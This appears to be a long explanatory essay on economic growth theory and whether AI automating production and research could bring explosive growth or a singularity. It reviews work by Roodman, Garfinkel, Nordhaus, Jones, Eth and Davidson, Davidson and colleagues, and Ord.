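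In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that one jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. When he estimated Roodman's B using only population data up to 1700, the plausible range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean a constant growth rate.

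Garfinkel also thinks Kremer's model attributes too much of the growth before modern times to inventions. Growth also came from farmers clearing new land and from crops spreading between regions. After 1500, potatoes and maize from the Americas helped feed a larger population in the Old World. That increase came from a one-time exchange of species and needn't have been part of any feedback loop.

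Kremer had anticipated some of the doubts about data, arguing that random errors would tend to hide the link between population and growth. An estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly. Roodman tested for a consistent bias by shifting all the figures up or down, the oldest ones most, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But neither answer fully addresses Garfinkel's objection, because a smooth shift can't show whether growth rose gradually or in one jump.

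In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a simpler check. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have grown 13,000-fold before the year 0, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up well before factories appeared. But he acknowledged that if output only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth, which is much more believable. One database gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75 percent for population in the year 1, so an error large enough to make that difference is quite possible.

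The evidence for a smooth acceleration before 1500 is therefore weak, though growth clearly rose between the first farms and the first factories. Roodman accepted in the same discussion that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, and he and Garfinkel agreed that this would not rule out another episode. DeLong, by contrast, argued in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013) that the great break came in the long nineteenth century and that people may never see another change as profound happen so fast.

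### Which period to trust

Steady growth over the last century is a more serious problem for the long-run curves than bad ancient data, because the modern figures are good. World output since 1960 has grown more slowly than Roodman's equation predicts, and the shortfall has tended to widen. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that TFP tends to rise by a constant amount instead of a constant percentage. If so, its growth rate falls as TFP rises, halving each time TFP doubles.

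One reply, from Open Philanthropy's plain-language account of Roodman's work, is that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of invention. Roodman also argues that theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. If higher output increases every input, including people and technology, a growth model almost never settles at a constant positive rate. Falling research productivity doesn't necessarily change this. In his example, output can stabilize only if β, which measures diminishing returns to research, is at least 10, and he estimates it at about 4 from American data.

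The better reply is that the loop broke when birth rates fell, so Kremer's model would predict steady growth afterwards. But this also undermines the date of 2047, because extending the old curve makes little sense unless something restores the loop. The long record therefore suggests that growth could accelerate again if machines can take the place of additional people, but it is little help in predicting when.

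How much weight the past century of steady growth deserves also depends on whether one measures time in years or in doublings of world output. The years since 1900 make up 1 percent of the period Roodman studied, which makes steady growth look like a brief exception. But world output doubled about 15 times between 10,000 BC and 2019, and about five of those doublings, a third of the total, came after 1900.

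The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of period. Extrapolating from data since 1870 suggests that income per person will keep growing by about 2 percent a year, while fitting Roodman's equation to data since 10,000 BC gives a 50 percent chance of infinite output by 2047. The modern period is the better guide as long as the supply of workers and researchers depends on how many children people have. If machines can fill those roles, the earlier period becomes more relevant, even though its data are much poorer.

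## Can standard growth models produce explosive growth?

"Explosive growth" here means growth of more than 30 percent a year. Economists have used Solow's model since the 1950s to explain steady growth, but it also gives growth of 20 or 30 percent a year if machines can do all the work that people do and are cheap for what they produce. This result follows from the model's ordinary rules for saving and investment, without a theory of research.

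### An economy that runs on machines

As long as production needs people, growth eventually stops unless technology improves. If capital's exponent is one third, for example, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26 percent.

If machines can do every job, an economy that doubles its machines has also doubled its workforce, so output doubles. Output is then proportional to capital:

Y = A K

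In this equation A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek interpret it as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If people save a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of capital wears out each year, then:

growth = s × A − d

Suppose two fully automated economies each save 25 percent of output and lose 5 percent of their capital a year.

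| | Less productive machines | More productive machines |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $300 | $300 |
| Output in a year | $100 | $300 |
| Output per unit of capital (A) | ⅓ | 1 |
| Saved and invested | $25 | $75 |
| Worn out | $15 | $15 |
| Added to capital | $10 | $60 |
| Growth | 3.3% | 20% |

The first economy has $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output, roughly like a rich country today. Although it has replaced all its workers with machines, it grows by only about 3 percent a year, a rate it could sustain without any new technology. Fast growth therefore requires cheap, productive machines as well as full automation. At these rates of saving and depreciation, growth reaches 30 percent a year only when A is 1.4, meaning that a machine produces goods worth its own price in less than nine months.

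Growth speeds up if the machines keep improving. If A starts at one third and rises by 2 percent a year, output growth begins at 5.3 percent, reaches 19 percent after 50 years and passes 30 percent after about 70. This is the "Type I" explosion that Aghion and colleagues describe, in which output stays finite.

People might respond to high returns by saving less, since they expect to be rich anyway. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people value future consumption, saving would not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. Saving might even rise, because people who live mainly on income from capital currently save a larger share of their income than people who live on wages.

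### How cheap the machines must be

Firms will build machine workers once doing so is more profitable than buying more ordinary equipment. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, this happens when a machine worker costs less than about twice the capital that each human worker uses. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $420,000 per worker, so the cost limit would be around $850,000. Rising wages raise this limit over time, and Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will eventually be profitable even if machines never become cheaper.

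But a machine can be worth building without bringing fast growth. If each machine worker cost $850,000, an extra dollar of capital would add only about 11 cents of output a year. Saving a quarter of that output would provide less than 3 cents for new capital, which would not replace the 5 cents lost each year to 5 percent depreciation.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be to produce explosive growth, assuming that technology otherwise stays fixed and depreciation is negligible. If the economy saves 25 percent of output, the maximum cost is about $21,000. They estimate the actual cost at $15,000, using 2023 prices for computing hardware and assuming software as efficient as the human brain. At that cost, their formula gives growth of about 38 percent a year.

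That estimate is very uncertain. It assumes that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the true figure is ten times higher, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth falls to 7.5 percent. Hardware prices have been halving roughly every two and a half years, so cheaper hardware could offset that increase in about eight years. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Adding $100,000 to the cost of every AI worker, around the price of an industrial welding system, would cut growth from 38 to 9 percent, although many jobs need no body and robots may become cheaper.

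In 2001, Hanson estimated in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* how much falling computer prices would affect growth. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years, population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology improves by 1 percent a year. In his model, world output grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years while people do most of the work. Once machines can take any job, growth rises to 45 percent a year and output doubles every 18 months. If people insist on human workers for a fifth of the work, output doubles every 27 months.

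Growth jumps in Hanson's model because the supply of workers comes to depend on computers instead of population, and computers become about 30 percent cheaper every year. If their price halved every four years instead, his formula would give growth of 25 percent. If their price stopped falling, growth would be 4.3 percent even if machines did all the work.

Hanson called his assumptions conservative. In his model, doubling all inputs less than doubles output, and faster growth does not speed up technological progress. But he made one generous assumption by applying the price trend for computers to everything that replaces a worker, including motors, batteries and mechanical hands, which may not become cheaper as fast as chips.

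### When automation leaves growth steady

Automation has gone on for two centuries without making growth explode, and a good model has to allow for that. Aghion and colleagues account for it with a task-based model in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the model's economy approaches steady growth.

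With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year eventually gives 2 percent growth. After 150 years, machines would do 78 percent of the tasks that people did at the start, and growth would still be 2 percent. In the simulation, capital's share of income levels off at around one third, even though people do a shrinking share of the work. This is due to the weak-link effect, in which the tasks people still do remain essential and expensive.

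This steady path requires automation to be gradual and existing machines not to become steadily better at the tasks they already do, unless those improvements exactly offset the effect of automation spreading capital over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out better machines is too extreme. When they let technology improve by 2 percent a year and chose a pace of automation that held capital's share constant, growth kept rising for 150 years. They could reproduce the recent American record only roughly, by alternating thirty-year periods with and without new automation.

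A singularity needs a stronger feedback: machines must also do research. Aghion and colleagues show that they need not do all of it. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, the condition can be written as

r / (1 − p) > β

Here p is the share of production tasks that machines do, r is their share of research tasks, and β measures diminishing returns to research. Trammell found and corrected an error in the original proof. Suppose β is 3. If machines do a third of production, explosive growth requires r to be more than 2, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1. If they do 80 percent of production, they must do more than 60 percent of research. But if the elasticity is below 1, any tasks left to humans prevent explosive growth, so machines must take over all of them.

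### Production, research or both

Trammell and Korinek's review classifies the models mainly by the work that machines take over. Each row of the table assumes that technology continues to improve.

| Machines replace people in | Further assumption | Result for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production only | Natural resources are not a limit | Growth rate keeps rising, without a singularity |
| Production only | Resources keep a fixed share of income | Growth settles at a higher constant rate |
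| Research only | Depends on how fast research gets harder | Anything from a modest rise to a singularity |
| Production and research | Usual case | Singularity |
| Production and research | Resources matter and research gets harder very fast | Faster growth, without a singularity |

Automating production affects growth more reliably than automating research alone, because it lets the economy build more of its own workforce. If only research is automated, output can still depend on people.

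Natural resources currently earn less than 5 percent of income. If their share were 5 percent after machines replaced labour, capital's share would rise from a third to 95 percent. TFP growth of 1.33 percent, which now supports 2 percent growth in income per person, would eventually support almost 27 percent growth in output.

Reaching very high growth could take a long time. If the machines started out only as productive as today's capital, with each unit producing one third of a unit of output, growth would begin at about 4.5 percent and take about 65 years to reach 12 percent. We can therefore infer little about the first few decades from a very high long-run growth rate in a model.

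Growth could also be fast in only part of the economy. If machines could build more machines without human help, but producing consumer goods still required people, the capital stock might grow by 20 percent a year while consumption grew by about 7 percent. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between machines and workers in producing consumer goods. Workers' share of income from consumer goods would stay constant. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case because it depends on that exact elasticity.

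### What the models assume about timing

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task that people can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can perform increasingly complex ones over time. If enough tasks always remain that only people can do, wages may rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse.

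Wages can fall before that, because workers may lose tasks faster than the economy builds machines. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, 100 workers and 300 machines, and one machine does as much as one worker. When machines can do 50 tasks, each of those tasks gets six machines and each remaining task gets two workers. When machines can do 80 tasks, each of those gets fewer than four machines and each remaining task gets five workers. Once machines can do more than 75 tasks, some workers would do better to go back to automated tasks and compete with the machines directly.

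Past that point, an extra machine is as useful as an extra worker, and the economy behaves as if it ran on machines alone. So if automation stays ahead of investment, growth depends on output per unit of capital, as in the earlier examples, even before machines can do everything.

Korinek and Suh calibrated their model to economic data. According to Trammell and Korinek's summary, wages in the model rise, then fall and stay low once machines can replace people. Other models produce different results for wages even where their results for output are similar. In Hanson's model, wages eventually fall about as fast as computer prices. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people and nothing else is scarce, wages rise quickly.

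GATE, which researchers at Epoch AI released in 2025, is a more ambitious attempt to predict the timing of the process. It models AI that speeds up its own development. Trammell and Korinek report that GATE predicts AI could do nearly all research within several years, followed by rapid economic growth, but they call some elements of its calibration speculative.

Any predicted date for explosive growth depends on assumptions about AI that growth theory cannot supply, such as how much computing power a task requires and how quickly that power becomes cheaper. The models show that explosive growth is possible if machines replace people in nearly all work, cost little and can multiply quickly, but not when, or whether, anyone will build such machines.

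### Signs in the data

The economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence that an economy was approaching this point, and proposed six tests for it in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; later journal version 2021). He uses "singularity" to mean growth above 20 percent a year, not infinite output.

His tests follow from a model in which information technology is a good but imperfect substitute for labour. In one simulation the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, the workforce is constant and technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year. Little seems to happen for decades, but then growth passes 20 percent around the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. After about 70 years, growth is too high to fit on the chart.

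Nordhaus ran six tests on American data up to about 2015, and two were weakly positive. Capital's share of income had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, a pace that would take it to 80 percent around 2100. The share of information technology and related assets in the capital stock was also rising, but would take more than a century to reach that level.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of the tests every month and adds other indicators.

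| Sign of approaching singularity | Nordhaus, data to about 2015 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 | Not tracked |
| Rising productivity growth | No | No break from recent rates |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Rising share of information capital | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
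| Rapid productivity growth that statistics miss | No | Not tracked |

Of the lab's 12 indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence. The lab considers none of them decisive. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both continue trends that are much older than ChatGPT, which can count as strong evidence because the lab compares each indicator with its level around 2010.

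The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of whether capital grows faster than output because explosive growth could produce either result. A construction boom would raise capital before output. But an economy that grows by 20 percent because its machines are very productive, like the second one in the earlier table, has much less capital per dollar of output than a rich country today.

A newer indicator comes closer to testing whether machines can reproduce themselves. The lab traces each dollar spent on electronics back through all the suppliers and calculates the share that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. If machines could build more machines without paid human work, this share would be 100 percent. It has stayed flat or fallen slightly. A sustained rise in the share, together with faster productivity growth, would be much better evidence than another year of rising capital income.

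Nordhaus's tests are better at detecting gradual change, and flat indicators still can't rule out a sudden one. In Hanson's simplest model, computers remain a small part of the economy until they become cheap enough to take any job, and then growth jumps. Trammell and Korinek point out that a boom that begins with automated research would also give little warning in economic statistics.

### Objections to explosive growth

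Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections and concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. They consider a probability below 20 percent unreasonably low, but warn against high confidence because the forecast applies the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

They take seriously the argument that electricity, computers and other inventions did not speed up growth, and they would apply it to most new technologies, including fusion power. They make an exception for AI that can replace workers because labour is the one major input that an economy cannot increase by investing more of its output. A better power source would not remove that limit. This is a good reply for AI that can replace workers, but it does not apply to AI that only helps them.

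Governments might restrict AI by limiting the training of large models, requiring human supervision, or applying copyright law. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the gains from evading them would be huge and the cost of training a given AI system keeps falling. They cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers defeated from the 1780s to the 1840s. But those bans were meant to stop technology from spreading abroad. Limits on using AI at home may be easier to enforce, since a hospital, for example, could not easily hide that it had dismissed its doctors.

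Automation could also be too gradual to produce explosive growth. If world output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, it would grow 12 percent a year. Over 35 years, the same rise would require 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the shorter period, based on estimates of how much more computing power full automation needs than the first economically important AI. They acknowledge that developing general-purpose robots could take much longer than automating office work.

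Physical limits seem far away by comparison. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of the habitable land, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the earth's surface. Even if land use had to rise in proportion to output, the economy would have room to grow more than 60-fold, which would take about 16 years at 30 percent a year. Growth would have to slow eventually, but not before it had been explosive for a considerable time.

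Limits on how fast people can build things are harder to dismiss, because power stations, mines and chip factories take years to complete. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and at times reached about 15, so 30 percent would be only twice the best rate on record, and AI would help to reach it. But China could copy factories and equipment that already existed elsewhere, while a world economy growing by 30 percent a year would have to expand every industry at once, including the ones that make the machines.

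They also argue that investment delays of a few years would reduce growth only slightly, but the automated economy that grows by 20 percent would slow more than that. Its growth would fall to 14 percent if new machines took two years to build, and to 10 percent if they took five.

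## What do the models say happens when AI automates research?

Trammell and Korinek found that automating research alone might not bring explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising. Much depends on how quickly research gets harder, which Jones also used to explain why growth has been steady.

### AI labour in Jones's equation

In Jones's ideas production function, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), the size of the population ultimately limits research effort, L.

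Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software. Let A be the efficiency of that software, meaning the number of AI researchers that can run on one unit of computing power, and let C be the amount of computing power. Research effort is then:

L = C × A

A data centre that runs 1,000 AI researchers can run 2,000 once the software is twice as efficient, without any new chips. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

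dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

growth of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates towards a singularity even with a fixed amount of computing power. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made a similar substitution in 1985 for AI that helps improve computer chips, as Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

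Automating research first causes a jump in research effort, because AI adds many researchers at once. A jump alone raises growth only for a while, as when a country in Jones's model suddenly doubles its number of scientists. But after automation, effort also rises every time the software improves, and this feedback can keep growth high or push it higher. With the values that roughly fit the whole American economy (λ of 1 and β of 3), the feedback is far too weak to do this, and each doubling of A would cut growth to a quarter of its previous rate. Explosive growth from software alone requires a field in which research gets harder much more slowly.

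The gap between λ and β also determines how soon the singularity comes. If A is growing at a continuous rate g when automation begins, the equation gives:

years to singularity = 1 / (g × (λ − β))

If software efficiency doubles every six months, its continuous growth rate is about 1.39 a year. The singularity then comes after about a year and a half if the gap is 0.5, seven years if it is 0.1, and 72 years if it is 0.01. Growth can therefore meet the condition for a singularity and still speed up very little for decades.

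### Could better software be enough?

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies this model to AI software. Davidson wrote the 2021 Open Philanthropy study and now works at Forethought, the research group that published the paper. "Intelligence explosion" is the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 term for machines designing ever better machines. Eth and Davidson ask whether this could happen through software alone, with no increase in hardware.

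They begin with the jump in research effort. Training a leading AI system takes much more computing power than running it, so the hardware that trained one in early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards. They expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. As a rough guess, the extra researchers would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. The jump could be much smaller at first. If an AI needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

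Eth and Davidson imagine a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Eth and Davidson then consider two cases, one where each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last and one where it takes one and a half times as many.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months taken |
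|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the number of researchers, so progress slows. In the second, the doubling times for efficiency add up to eight months, at which point efficiency becomes infinite.

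Eth and Davidson summarise the balance with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. In Jones's notation r is λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. If the first doubling takes 30 days and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

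Economists can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing past software improvements with the growth in human effort. Eth and Davidson use estimates from Epoch AI. The most relevant is 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The others are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan within given limits), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Good data are scarce, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes frequent measurements of software research as "the exception rather than the rule".

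Eth and Davidson then argue that r could be up to twice as high if it included improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps twice as high again if it included new abilities as well as efficiency. That gives a range of about 1 to 4. But if hardware is fixed, adding AI researchers does not make it possible to run more experiments, and allowing for this lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2. These adjustments are larger than most of the differences between the original estimates, and they are based mostly on judgement. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "decently likely" if people do not prevent it, which is about as strong a claim as their evidence supports.

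Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are more doubtful in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They also estimate r for language models and get a central figure above 1, but they measure effort by counting published papers in the field. This leaves out ideas from other fields, such as image recognition, which contributed some important parts of language models. A broader measure of effort could raise or lower r.

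Ho and Whitfill's more serious objection concerns computing power. They estimate that a leading AI company spends about two thirds of its research budget on computing and one third on people. If AI multiplied only the researchers, they calculate that the effective r would fall by a factor of three, which would put all their estimates of r below 1. This calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between computing power and researchers. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power eventually halts the acceleration, however high r is. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but their two methods gave conflicting results.

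Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. That helps if the results of small experiments also hold for large systems, but it helps much less if researchers can test an idea only at full scale and full scale keeps growing.

### A network of research and production

Hardware could also improve. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that automating software research alone would make AI progress accelerate. It gives rough odds of 65 percent for automating chip design alone and 80 percent for automating chip production, which would also need robots. When several of these feedback loops operate together, their values of r add up. The odds for all three together are about 90 percent, but they leave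 out regulation and other human obstacles.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put these loops into a model of the whole economy. It has four sectors. Software research makes AI more efficient, hardware research makes chips better for their price, and general research raises productivity everywhere else. The fourth sector produces goods and services, and part of its output pays for more chips. The amount of AI labour is then:

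AI labour = software efficiency × chip performance per dollar × spending on chips

AI does some share of the tasks in each sector, and this creates two feedback loops. In the technological feedback loop, AI labour improves software and chips, which increases the amount of AI labour. In the economic feedback loop, AI labour raises output, and higher output pays for more chips and more research. Growth is explosive if:

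fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or general research (A). Each β measures diminishing returns in one of the three kinds of research, and 1−α is labour's share of income.

The condition is easier to understand by following an extra 1 percent of AI labour through the economy:

1. In production, output eventually rises by fY percent, which pays for fY percent more chips.
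2. In software research, effort rises by fS percent. Because of diminishing returns, software efficiency eventually rises by fS/βS percent.
3. Chips improve by fH/βH percent in the same way.
4. General research raises TFP by fA/βA percent. Firms then invest more, as in Solow's model, so output rises by fA/((1−α)βA) percent and pays for that many more chips.

The sum is the further increase in AI labour that results from the first 1 percent increase. If this further increase is more than 1 percent, each round of growth is larger than the one before, and growth accelerates. If it is less, the rounds shrink and growth settles down.

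Davidson and colleagues take the values of β from past research, including the estimates by Bloom and his co-authors. Labour's share is about 0.6.

| Sector | β | Research effort needed for the same growth after technology doubles | Weight of each automated task in the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | | | 1 |
| Software research | 1 | 2 times | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 5 |
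| General research | 3.1 | 8.6 times | 0.54 |

The β for hardware is low because chips improved extremely fast. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent, and the ratio of those two rates is about 0.2. Although chips were the clearest case of falling research productivity, chip research got harder more slowly, for the amount of progress it produced, than research in the rest of the economy.

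With these values, the share of tasks that AI must do to reach the threshold depends mostly on whether it can do hardware research.

| Where AI does tasks | Share needed |
|---|---|
| All four sectors | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Production and general research only | 65% |
| Software research only | 100% |

Software research alone reaches the threshold only when AI does all of it, and even then software efficiency grows at a constant rate. Without its software and hardware terms, the same formula gives the 65 percent figure and reduces to the condition that Aghion and his co-authors derived for an economy with a single kind of research. Hardware accounts for most of the difference between 65 and 13 percent.

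The 13 percent therefore depends heavily on chips continuing to improve as easily as they have in the past. If β for hardware were 1 instead of 0.2, AI would have to do 28 percent of tasks in all four sectors. Forethought's note considers several reasons why β might be higher. Part of past chip research was physical work and equipment that AI researchers could not replace, and some experts think current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits.

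Growth also responds more strongly to automation as the economy nears the threshold. When AI does 4 percent of tasks in every sector, an extra 1 percent of AI labour grows to 1.4 percent after all rounds of feedback. At 8 percent of tasks it grows to 2.5 percent, and at 12 percent to more than 10 percent. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in their column on the model, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that automating 8 percent of tasks would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

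These thresholds are low partly because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so plentiful AI work can always make up for scarce human work. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that human bottlenecks would weaken the feedback, but find that fast enough automation of new tasks could offset this. In the model, a task is automated only if AI can do it without a person. Using AI to write a report faster does not automate the task in this sense, so surveys of AI use do not measure how close the economy is to 13 percent.

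### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other three sectors. Starting from recent trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

The condition explains why such a small amount of automation outside software matters:

0.05 + 1/1 + 0.05/0.2 + 0.05/(0.6 × 3.1) = 1.33

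Software contributes 1.00, which equals the threshold for explosive growth. The other three terms add 0.33, including 0.25 from hardware research, and bring the sum to 1.33. Without automated software research, the sum would be 0.33 and growth would not be explosive.

The singularity comes quickly because AI was already improving very fast. According to the column, the world's stock of AI computing power had doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed to train a model to a given level had fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. In an economy that started at 2 percent growth, the same feedback would take much longer to have a visible effect.

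The column calls the simulation an "illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration". The simulation leaves out bottlenecks from human tasks and assumes that software research is automated. The result also depends on β for software, which is uncertain. If λ is 1, Eth and Davidson's range for r of 0.5 to 2 corresponds to a β of 2 to 0.5.

| | βS = 0.5 | βS = 1 | βS = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share needed in software research only | 50% | 100% | Not possible |
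| Share needed in software and hardware research | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Share needed in all four sectors | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| Sum with the simulation's automation | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.83 |

Changing β for software barely affects the threshold for automation in all four sectors, because software is a small part of the sum that determines it. The simulation is much more sensitive. If β for software is above about 1.5, the simulated economy falls below the threshold and has no singularity. With a β of 2, restoring the singularity would require AI to do about 8 percent of the tasks outside software research instead of 5 percent.

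### How long does each generation take?

In all these equations, growth depends on a power of A, and any growth that keeps accelerating ends in a singularity. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, shows that this is a result of the chosen formula. His main example is:

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log A, so it rises slowly with A. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others make discoveries. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year and A starts at 10, A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10 million billion after four. A eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but it is finite on every date. Aghion and colleagues would call this a Type I explosion.

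Few formulas of this kind produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity, and Ord would consider such growth little more than a curiosity if AI improved continuously. But AI improves in steps, because each system has to be designed and trained before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

Whether AI improves continuously or in steps makes a large difference. If A starts at 1 and dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after one year. Suppose instead that each AI system takes a year to build its successor, which raises A by A². Over the first five years, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, but it never becomes infinite. The same is true if each generation takes an hour, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount.

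A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. If the generations take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, they all fit into four years. If they take 1 year, then ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity. Ord proves that there is a singularity exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements add up to infinity. Adding the same amount each time is enough to meet the second condition.

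Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades, and improving the methods for a model's main training takes months. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from doing so to run out quickly unless the model itself improves.

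Eth and Davidson had considered the same obstacle and were more optimistic. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could make the next training run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective computing power. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Ord accepts that runs could get shorter but expects them to reach a minimum length.

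Ord has the stronger case about a literal singularity, but hardly anyone expects one. His argument matters more for how fast growth could become. If AI generations had a minimum length and each improved on the last by the same proportion, growth would accelerate until generations reached that length, then stay at a constant rate until AI approached some other limit. That rate could be very high. If software efficiency doubled with each generation and a generation took a month, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold in a year.

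An r above 1 in today's data is some evidence for a singularity but can't establish one, because whether one happens depends on the whole future path of progress. For example, progress of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would be accelerating, but it would never reach a singularity if the pattern continued.

### What the models leave out

The models mostly track the number of AI researchers and largely leave out how intelligent they are. In Jones's equation with AI labour, better software adds more copies of the same researcher. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But unlimited copies may achieve less than the equation implies. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably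 have little effect on the world.

Jones's equation also has no limit on how much research can happen at once. In the equation, enough researchers can make any amount of progress in almost no time, but in practice people and AI systems have to wait for experiments to finish. Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how much progress additional researchers can add, but its parameters are even harder to estimate. Economists developed the original equation for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, but here they apply it to inputs that might grow a thousandfold in a few years.

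None of the models predicts when AI will be able to do the research. The economist has to choose the shares of tasks that are automated and enter them as inputs. Davidson and colleagues describe their results as showing what is possible, and their six years begin only when AI does all software research. If one economist expected AI to reach that point in 2028 and another in 2060, they could accept every equation and parameter in the model and still disagree by 32 years about when growth would take off.

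## How far would tasks that stay with people slow growth?

Many economists doubt Davidson and colleagues' assumption that plentiful AI work could make up for scarce human work. If everything the economy makes needs some work that only people can do, output can't keep growing much faster than that work does, however cheap the rest becomes. This is the main economic argument against a rapid acceleration in growth.

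### A ceiling set by the slower task

Suppose an economy builds houses, and each house takes design and construction. A standard formula combines the two tasks:

Y = (½ D^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ C^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

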